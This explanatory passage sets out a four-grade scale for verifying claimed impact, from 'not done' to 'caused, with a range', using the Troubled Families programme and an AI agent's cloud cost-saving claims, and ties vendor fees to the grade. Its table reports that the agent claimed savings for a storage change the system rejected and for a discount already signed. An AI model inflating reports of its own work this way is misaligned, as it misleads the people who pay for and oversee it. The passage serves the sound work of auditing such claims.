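The programme closed on 31 March 2025. The Department for Education's *Supporting Families* (2025) credits it with 858,179 successful family outcomes since 2012. That total includes the first phase and still counts families who improved whether or not the programme caused the improvement.

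### A verdict in four grades

A company that can only accept or reject a claim will often accept too much, because the work was real and something did improve. Four grades make it possible to record exactly how far the evidence goes:

1. **Not done.** The records show that the agent didn't complete the action.
2. **Done without change.** The agent acted, but its action made no difference to the system or the bill.
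3. **Changed, cause unknown.** The result improved, but the evidence can't show how much the agent contributed.
4. **Caused, with a range.** A comparison supports an effect, and the report gives its size, the months it covers and the assumption behind each end of the range.

The first phase of Troubled Families belongs in the third grade. In the cloud example, the final invoice showed a fall of $85,000, and the claims end up in all four:

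| Part of the claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper storage, $25,000 | Not done | The system rejected the command |
| Supplier discount, $35,000 | Done without change | The agent sent an email, but the company had already signed the agreement |
| Rest of the fall in the bill, $10,000 | Changed, cause unknown | Traffic may have fallen, but no record settles it |
| Idle servers, $40,000 | Caused, $24,000 to $34,000 in April | Finance's replacement server costs $6,000, and the engineer might have deleted $10,000 worth of the same servers |

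The verdict on the servers covers only April, and any saving in later months is still a forecast.

The company can also use the grades to set the fee. A vendor with a 20% share would have received $20,000 for April on the original claim of $100,000. It receives $4,800 at the lower end of the supported range and $6,800 at the upper end. The company can pay the lower amount at once and hold the other $2,000 until it checks whether those servers were on the engineer's task list. If the vendor thinks future fees will be too low, it can offer to pay for a holdout, which would narrow the range for the agent's later work.
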